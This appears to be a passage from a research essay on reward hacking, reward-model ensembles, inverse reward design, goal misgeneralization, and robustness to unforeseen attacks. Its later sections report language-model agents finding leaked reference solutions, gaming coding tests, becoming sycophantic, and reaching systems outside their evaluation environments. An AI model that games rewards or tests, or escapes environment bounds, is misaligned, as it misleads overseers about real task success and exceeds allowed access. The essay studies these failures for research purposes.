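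Averaging reward models still helps, because a search also selects responses whose scores are too high by chance. Among 32 responses of equal quality, the largest error averages about 0.83 with one model and 0.37 with the mean of five. These chance errors are a bigger problem than the shared bonus with one model, but a smaller one with five.

Averaging can also make a wrong choice more likely. Suppose a plain response has quality 1.0, and another has quality 0.7 but scores 1.2 before random error because it has the feature. A single model scores the worse response higher 64% of the time, and the mean of five models does so 79% of the time. If the plain response were better by more than 0.5, averaging would make the right choice more likely instead.

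### Seeds, fine-tuning and pretraining

The first systematic test of such groups, called ensembles, was encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five much smaller proxies. The five proxies were trained on the same data and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

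For best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% with flipped labels. Optimizing the ensemble's lowest score, or its mean with a penalty for disagreement, did not lead to over-optimization, but optimizing the plain mean did when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

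Coste and colleagues state that using the lowest score works as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. This condition was easier to meet in their setup than it may be with human raters. They flipped labels at random, so the errors favored no particular feature, whereas human raters can share a bias.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from real people and varied more of the training. They pretrained five language models from scratch on a large body of general text at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times to score responses, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time.

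On a Reddit summarization task, responses chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting model 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and one that varied the pretraining reached 90%. Varying the pretraining evidently turns some of $z$ into $\xi$, although all five networks still shared a design, a source of text and a set of human comparisons.

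Some errors remained after reinforcement learning against the ensemble with varied pretraining. Summaries were twice as long. An assistant trained for helpfulness gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. In that data, lists were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these errors to all ensemble members extrapolating in the same wrong direction far from their training data. This explanation fits the lists less well than the other cases, because only three of the five members also led to about 50% lists when used alone.

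The evaluation had the same weakness. The team first judged results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which could not reveal any errors it shared with the ensemble. Evaluation with a separate language model that lacked this training revealed more reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the response.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the models' scores alone. If every model scores a response 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 6.5 with every model scoring 0.5 too high. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence or a further assumption.

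They also calculate how many independent models an ensemble is worth. If $J$ models have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalents may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge is indistinguishable from an error that all the models share.

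In another test, five models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% when answers were ranked by the lowest of their five scores and 7.5% when they were ranked by the best single model. No rule was clearly better than the mean, which fits the arithmetic above, but 120 problems are too few to detect small differences.

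### Different model families

If shared pretraining causes shared errors, mixing networks from different developers should help. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports the premise. Reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma had systematically different value biases, even when the amount and source of preference data were the same.

The second half has held up less well. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average judgment of four language models from four families. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but with enough training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the mistakes of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Using models from different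 families evidently doesn't guarantee different errors, though the result is only suggestive here because these judges were not reward models trained on preferences.

### Repairing the errors that someone has named

Developers now rely less on reward models where a program can check the result, as with mathematical answers or computer code, but counseling and creative writing have no such check. Making reward models larger does not solve the problem. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and one altered to win an undeserved score. The models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average. On an attack called hedge stripping, which presumably removes expressions of doubt, one model did so in only 21% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

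Several recent methods target known biases. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes scores less sensitive to length and to sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth. But according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting for length alone can push optimization toward features that correlate with length, such as sycophancy and a confident tone. In the worked example, this would be like removing the 0.5 bonus and leaving the 0.4 bonus as the best remaining exploit.

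In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) search for unknown errors instead. They train a second language model to write poor responses that score highly, then add these responses to the reward model's training data. They report that this made later training more stable. The method resembles the adversaries that push on simulated robots. Both need outside information, which here is a way to recognize that a high-scoring response is poor.

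In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether fixing the discovered errors is enough. They trained a language model to write counseling replies, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences to score them. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a parallel experiment on fiction, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

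The team collected the counseling exploits, built about 15,000 new comparisons that marked them as worse, and added these to the original set of roughly 30,000. The retrained reward model was about as accurate on test data as before (78.6% versus 78.5%). Optimizing against it produced exploits again, most of them different from the earlier ones.

Their own remedy adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 responses with their scores and looks for patterns that the reward model seems to favor. It can then add a penalty to a list, and a judge applies the list to every response:

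$$r_{\text{new}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x, y)$$

Here $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. In the worked example, such a penalty would exactly cancel the bonus. With the penalty, the counseling benchmark score late in training was 3.84 instead of 3.39. So a language model that had no part in the scoring could detect errors that the reward model missed, but only after a pattern had appeared in several responses. That is too late if a single bad response does serious harm.

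To exploit an error, the search also has to find the behavior that the error rewards. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in rewards based on written criteria. Training exploited some of them but not others, possibly because the behavior that the others favored was too rare for the search to find.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

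Inverse reward design tries to prevent exploits before they appear. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a designer who writes a reward with certain environments in mind. The robot treats that reward as evidence about what she wants, and relies on it only where those environments would have tested it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that must reach a target on a grid. The designer expects dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favors short routes and penalizes grass. The real map also has lava, which she forgot. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava.

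Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights she wrote for features such as distance and terrain, and $w^*$ the weights that express what she really wants. Let $\bar\phi(\tilde w)$ be the average features of the routes that result from optimizing $\tilde w$ on the maps she had in mind. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^* \cdot \bar\phi(\tilde w)\bigr)$$

A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behavior she truly values on those maps, and $\beta$ sets how reliable she is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. Her maps had no lava, so the weight on lava could not affect behavior there, and the written reward gives no information about what that weight should be.

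The robot then samples several possible rewards and plans for the worst case. Suppose each step scores −1, a six-step route crosses one cell of lava, and a ten-step route avoids it. Under the written reward, the routes score −6 and −10, so a robot that follows it literally crosses the lava. If the sampled weights on lava are 5, 0 and −8, their mean is −1, and a robot that plans for the mean still crosses, because the routes score −7 and −10. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the longer route, because the lava route scores −14 when the weight is −8.

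### Does the missing feature have to be represented?

In the first simulated tests, the robot reliably avoided lava. It had a separate indicator for lava that the designer had not used. This setup was favorable because someone had already given the overlooked danger its own variable.

In a harder test, the robot had no terrain indicator. It observed 50 numbers for each cell, and their distribution depended on the terrain. A reward fitted to raw observations of dirt, grass and targets gave lava arbitrary values, but many other rewards would have fitted the known terrains equally well and penalized lava. The robot considered some of those rewards too, so it usually avoided lava. When the designer used a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, the robot did noticeably worse, because it had to reason about terrain that the classifier had already labeled, sometimes wrongly.

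The method needs observations in which lava looks different from other terrain, and a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward. It does not need a variable named "lava". If lava produced the same 50 numbers as dirt, caution would not help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as colors, because their rewards are weighted sums and no weighted sum of color values is likely to express the right preference. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that the true reward lies in a given set, and Chen and colleagues needed a similar assumption for domain randomization.

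Within that limit, inverse reward design handles uncertainty better than an ensemble of seeds does. Five fine-tuned networks are only five of the many reward functions that fit the data, and they may all extrapolate the same way. Inverse reward design also considers rewards that extrapolate in opposite directions. Applied to the assistant's lists, it might have detected that the human data contained little information about answers made up mostly of lists, and kept the share near 8%.

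This caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. It gives little protection if the evidence is misleading. The method allows for random mistakes by the designer, but not for a consistent bias.

### People can be asked again

With a reward model, unlike with a cable or a chip, someone often knows the missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot ask the designer about cases where the possible rewards differ. Developers can likewise show people the responses a language model produces after training. A reader can see everything that produced the high score, because it is all in the text, whereas Thompson and Layzell never found where their chip stored the length of a pulse.

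New comparisons change $z$ directly, because they cover responses that were missing from the original data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and optimizing again, with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

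The retraining by Baldo and colleagues is weaker evidence about asking people for new preferences than it may seem, because the team chose the preferred responses automatically. It chose them partly for their high scores from the old reward model, so that model's other errors may have carried into the new data. Psychologists, if asked, might have objected to more than the exploits on the list. But raters who read one reply at a time may see nothing wrong with one that begins with "Okay", because that opening is a problem only when most replies use it.

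Collecting more ratings helps least when the raters are the source of the error. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that people systematically reward sycophantic responses. A thousand more comparisons from such raters would make the reward model score flattery highly with more confidence. In mathematics, a program that checks answers can expose this kind of error. But in counseling, Baldo and colleagues note that psychiatrists agree poorly about language models' responses even when they use the same carefully calibrated criteria.

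## Learned goals and the features that never varied in training

Training selects a policy by the reward it earns in the training environments. Even if that reward has no errors, more than one goal may earn it in full, so the policy may learn an unintended one. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system competently pursues a goal in new conditions, even though that goal matched the intended one only in training.

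In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goals by behavior alone. They say a system has a goal if it performs the matching task well, whether or not anything in its network represents that goal. A robot that walks steadily to the wrong room might be a case of goal misgeneralization, because it has kept its skills. Falling over on ice doesn't qualify, because the robot has lost a skill.

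### A coin that never moved

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents handle new levels. A program builds each level from a number called a seed. It can generate as many levels as researchers want, and they vary widely in difficulty. The character starts at the far left and gets a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle on the way is fatal.

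In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of this game and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

More varied levels of the same kind could not have ruled this out. Let $c$ be the coin's position and $\xi$ everything else that the program varies. Write $J_{\text{coin}}$ for how often a policy reaches the coin and $J_{\text{end}}$ for how often it reaches the end. In training, the coin is always at the end, so

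$$J_{\text{coin}}(\theta, \xi, c_{\text{end}}) = J_{\text{end}}(\theta, \xi, c_{\text{end}}) \quad \text{for all } \xi$$

The averages are then equal for every distribution $p(\xi)$, however wide. The score cannot favor either goal, so the goal the network learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be the goal that uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

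A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily accidental successes can hide the problem in a test. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running through a level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is also hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues' agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, moving past the spot where the estimate was highest. The two components had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin.

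In another game, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Color and shape had always gone together in training, so the agent had no way to learn which one mattered.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels made agents pursue the coin much more often in the test, and larger shares helped more.

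This is far less variation than the 57% needed in the earlier worked example, because the exploiting design there earned a bonus that the honest design did not. Running to the end of a CoinRun level earns no more than seeking the coin, so $b$ equals $h - t$ in the threshold formula, $1 - (h - t)/b$. The threshold is therefore zero, and moving the coin in any share of levels gives the coin-seeking policy the higher average.

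The advantage is small, though. If an agent that runs to the end still hits 59% of moved coins, moving the coin in 2% of levels lowers its average reward by about 0.08 points per level, out of a possible 10. That difference was apparently enough in CoinRun, but training will not necessarily find the policy with the higher average reward. In a maze game where the reward, a piece of cheese, had always been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a region around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Agents may learn less from small changes around a fixed value than from a few large ones, although the two experiments used different games.

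The coin's position, like the friction of the gripper pads, was a modeled parameter that nobody had varied, so randomizing it was easy. But someone first had to realize that the position needed to vary, and training on 100,000 levels would not have revealed that.

The 2023 follow-up tried to avoid this requirement with a method that keeps learning on the new levels without reward information. Its agent went back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck at the end. Nobody had to tell the agent which feature had changed, but it did need access to levels where the coin had moved.

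Shah and colleagues give an example in which a feature varied in training without anyone randomizing it directly. Their agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing one whenever a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on episodes of that length can do well by always preferring shields to apples.

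In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed every monster, and the agent trained on short episodes then kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200. The longer training episodes had included periods without monsters, so nobody needed to make "monsters present" a parameter. However, the program could already produce those periods, and running it for longer would not add an effect that it lacked.

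### Image classifiers and unforeseen attacks

These games show what happens when one feature stays fixed, but not how far protection against the changes included in training extends to changes left out. The closest controlled test comes from image classification. A classifier can fail on an image that has been slightly altered to mislead it. In adversarial training, a program keeps searching for such alterations as the classifier trains, and the classifier learns from the altered images. Researchers can then attack the finished classifier with a kind of alteration it never trained on.

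Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers this way. The most common attack, called $L_\infty$, can change every pixel's value by up to a fixed amount. They tested the classifiers against eight attacks, including this one, warping, and simulated fog and snow. Their mean score for unforeseen attacks covers six of the eight, excluding $L_\infty$ and a related attack called $L_2$, which limits the total change across the image. A score of 100 means a classifier did as well as the best ones trained against that attack.

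| Largest pixel change in training, out of 255 | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against $L_\infty$ | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack tripled the classifier's score against unforeseen attacks. But beyond a certain strength, more training against $L_\infty$ made the classifier worse against unforeseen attacks. An engineer who tested only against $L_\infty$ would have missed this. The loss of accuracy on unaltered images probably explains only part of the decline, because a classifier trained against $L_2$ had an even lower accuracy of 68.3% but scored 50.5 against the unforeseen attacks.

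Training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks together took twice as much computation as training against $L_2$ alone, and it raised the best score against unforeseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9. Mixing random image edits, which takes less computation, raised an ordinary classifier's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training.

In a later version of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues used a larger image collection and eight unforeseen attacks. A standard classifier got 1.6% of the attacked images right. Training against $L_\infty$ attacks raised this to 10.0%, though the trained classifier got 38.9% right under a milder version of the attack it had trained on. DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a huge set of images, did better on the unforeseen attacks but still got only 27.7% right. It differs from the smaller classifiers in several ways, so it is unclear which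 difference helped.

Kaufmann and colleagues also found a more successful way to train against several attacks. On a set of small images, a method that learns which perturbations to train on reached 51.1%, compared with 21.4% for what they call the best classifier trained on a single attack. But elsewhere they report 45.8% on the same benchmark for a classifier trained only against $L_2$ attacks, so the real gain may be closer to five points.

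These tests are harsher than most physical surprises because a program picks the most damaging version of each attack. Random versions did only moderate harm. Ordinary physical effects, such as cable friction, are not selected for the damage they do, so the figures probably exaggerate the danger from an effect that a robot encounters by chance. The figures are more relevant to loopholes, because an optimizer searching for extra reward also concentrates on the cases where its score is most wrong.

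Later work has not removed the limitation. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained classifiers defend well only against the kinds of attack they trained on. Methods that clean up the image before classifying it did better than adversarial training against unseen kinds of attack but worse against familiar ones. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial attacks, notes that little theory exists to predict which unforeseen attacks a defense will handle. It also reports that stronger regularization, a penalty added during training, improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

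*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) updates the classifier as new attacks appear, which helps only after someone has discovered an attack. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the robustness of image classifiers as largely unsolved for a decade.

### Leaked answers in varied environments

Language-model agents now train in large collections of environments. An agent might repair a bug in a sandbox (an isolated computer), where automatic tests determine its reward. Developers often build these tasks from public software whose bugs someone has already fixed, so a common loophole is to find the published fix.

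*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents found the reference solution in the software's version history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, calls leaked solutions a recurring failure. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during training, despite an audit beforehand. It describes broken tasks as well as leaks. One public collection exposed the solution through its version history, and another revealed the names of hidden tests.

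These tasks involve different programs and bugs, but many can share the same leak because of how developers build them. Adding more tasks built that way repeats the loophole, much as adding reward models with the same pretraining can preserve a shared error.

The MiMo team therefore used a separate "hack agent" to search its environments for weaknesses. They repaired what the agent found and ran it again until it found no more successful exploits. This does not require a list of loopholes, but any that the agent misses will remain. *Avalon-M1* reports that a MiMo coding environment contained reference solutions, although the hack agent may not have checked that environment.

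Designers can also misjudge where an environment ends. In 2026 evaluations, agents reached real systems that the evaluations' designers had assumed were inaccessible, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

### Does hacking carry over to new environments?

Several teams have deliberately trained models in environments with loopholes to see what else the models learn. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some of these types, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used the types left out of training much more often. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the instructions explicitly asked them to hack. Training on the same variety of exploits can therefore affect different models differently.

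*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* covers similar training of two larger models in environments chosen to include many different hacks. After training, the models cheated in some unfamiliar settings, including a chess test. But they sometimes ignored shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, so the post describes the generalization as real but partial.

Hacking can also spread between quite different tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

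In the same paper, the hack detectors generalized less evenly. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, a detector trained on either sycophancy or answer padding scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but transfer to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Training the defense on all three hacks worked well on all three, but this doesn't show how well it would work on a fourth.

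Other safeguards reduce hacking without eliminating it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that telling models to obey the rules lowered the hacking rate but did not bring it to zero. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained models to follow stated rules or values before training them in hackable coding environments, but the models still hacked on held-out tasks.

Most of these experiments show how hacking spreads from flawed environments, but not whether a wider variety of sound environments would reduce hacking in new ones. *Corecraft* comes closer to testing the benefits of variety. It trained a model on realistic office tasks, which raised the model's success rate on held-out tasks from 25.37% to 36.76%, with smaller gains on two outside benchmarks. The paper attributes these gains to the quality, diversity and realism of the environments, but it measured task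 success, which can improve whether or not hacking declines.

### Variety and capability

Some researchers expect that training with enough variety will produce general competence, even in cases nobody listed. The robot hand fits this view, since it adapted as it worked and kept going with its fingers strapped together. The gains from random image edits fit it too.

A more capable agent might also have less reason to cheat, because it finds the same tasks easier. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that models generally hacked more as tasks became harder.

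The opposing view is that a more capable optimizer searches further outside the designer's list. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a world model and a learned reward. If the reward is biased, a better world model makes the policy pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to follow an expert through a series of targets. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the targets in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and collected large penalties, whereas an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

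Some evidence from language models supports this concern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after pretraining was associated with substantially more hacking on identical tasks. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models to find loopholes in simulated regulations. With realistic regulations, the models kept adapting after researchers closed each loophole. Realistic training also produced a general skill at finding loopholes. Models trained only on regulations based on historical cases found a larger share of the loopholes in two unfamiliar sets than models trained directly on those sets. The largest gap was more than 15 percentage points.

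Both views can be right, depending on whether the unlisted feature lowers or raises the score. Strapping a robot hand's fingers together makes its task harder, so a more competent policy will try to overcome the problem. But the same general competence may help an agent find and use a leaked answer, because that makes its task easier.

An experiment could distinguish the two views by training copies of one model, each on a more varied set of sound environments than the last, and testing them on a kind of loophole absent from all the training environments. If variety teaches models to do the intended task, hacking should decline as variety grows, even when the loophole is easy to find. If capability mainly extends the search, obvious exploits may become rarer as models solve more tasks honestly, but exploits that take more skill to find should become more common, especially with longer training.
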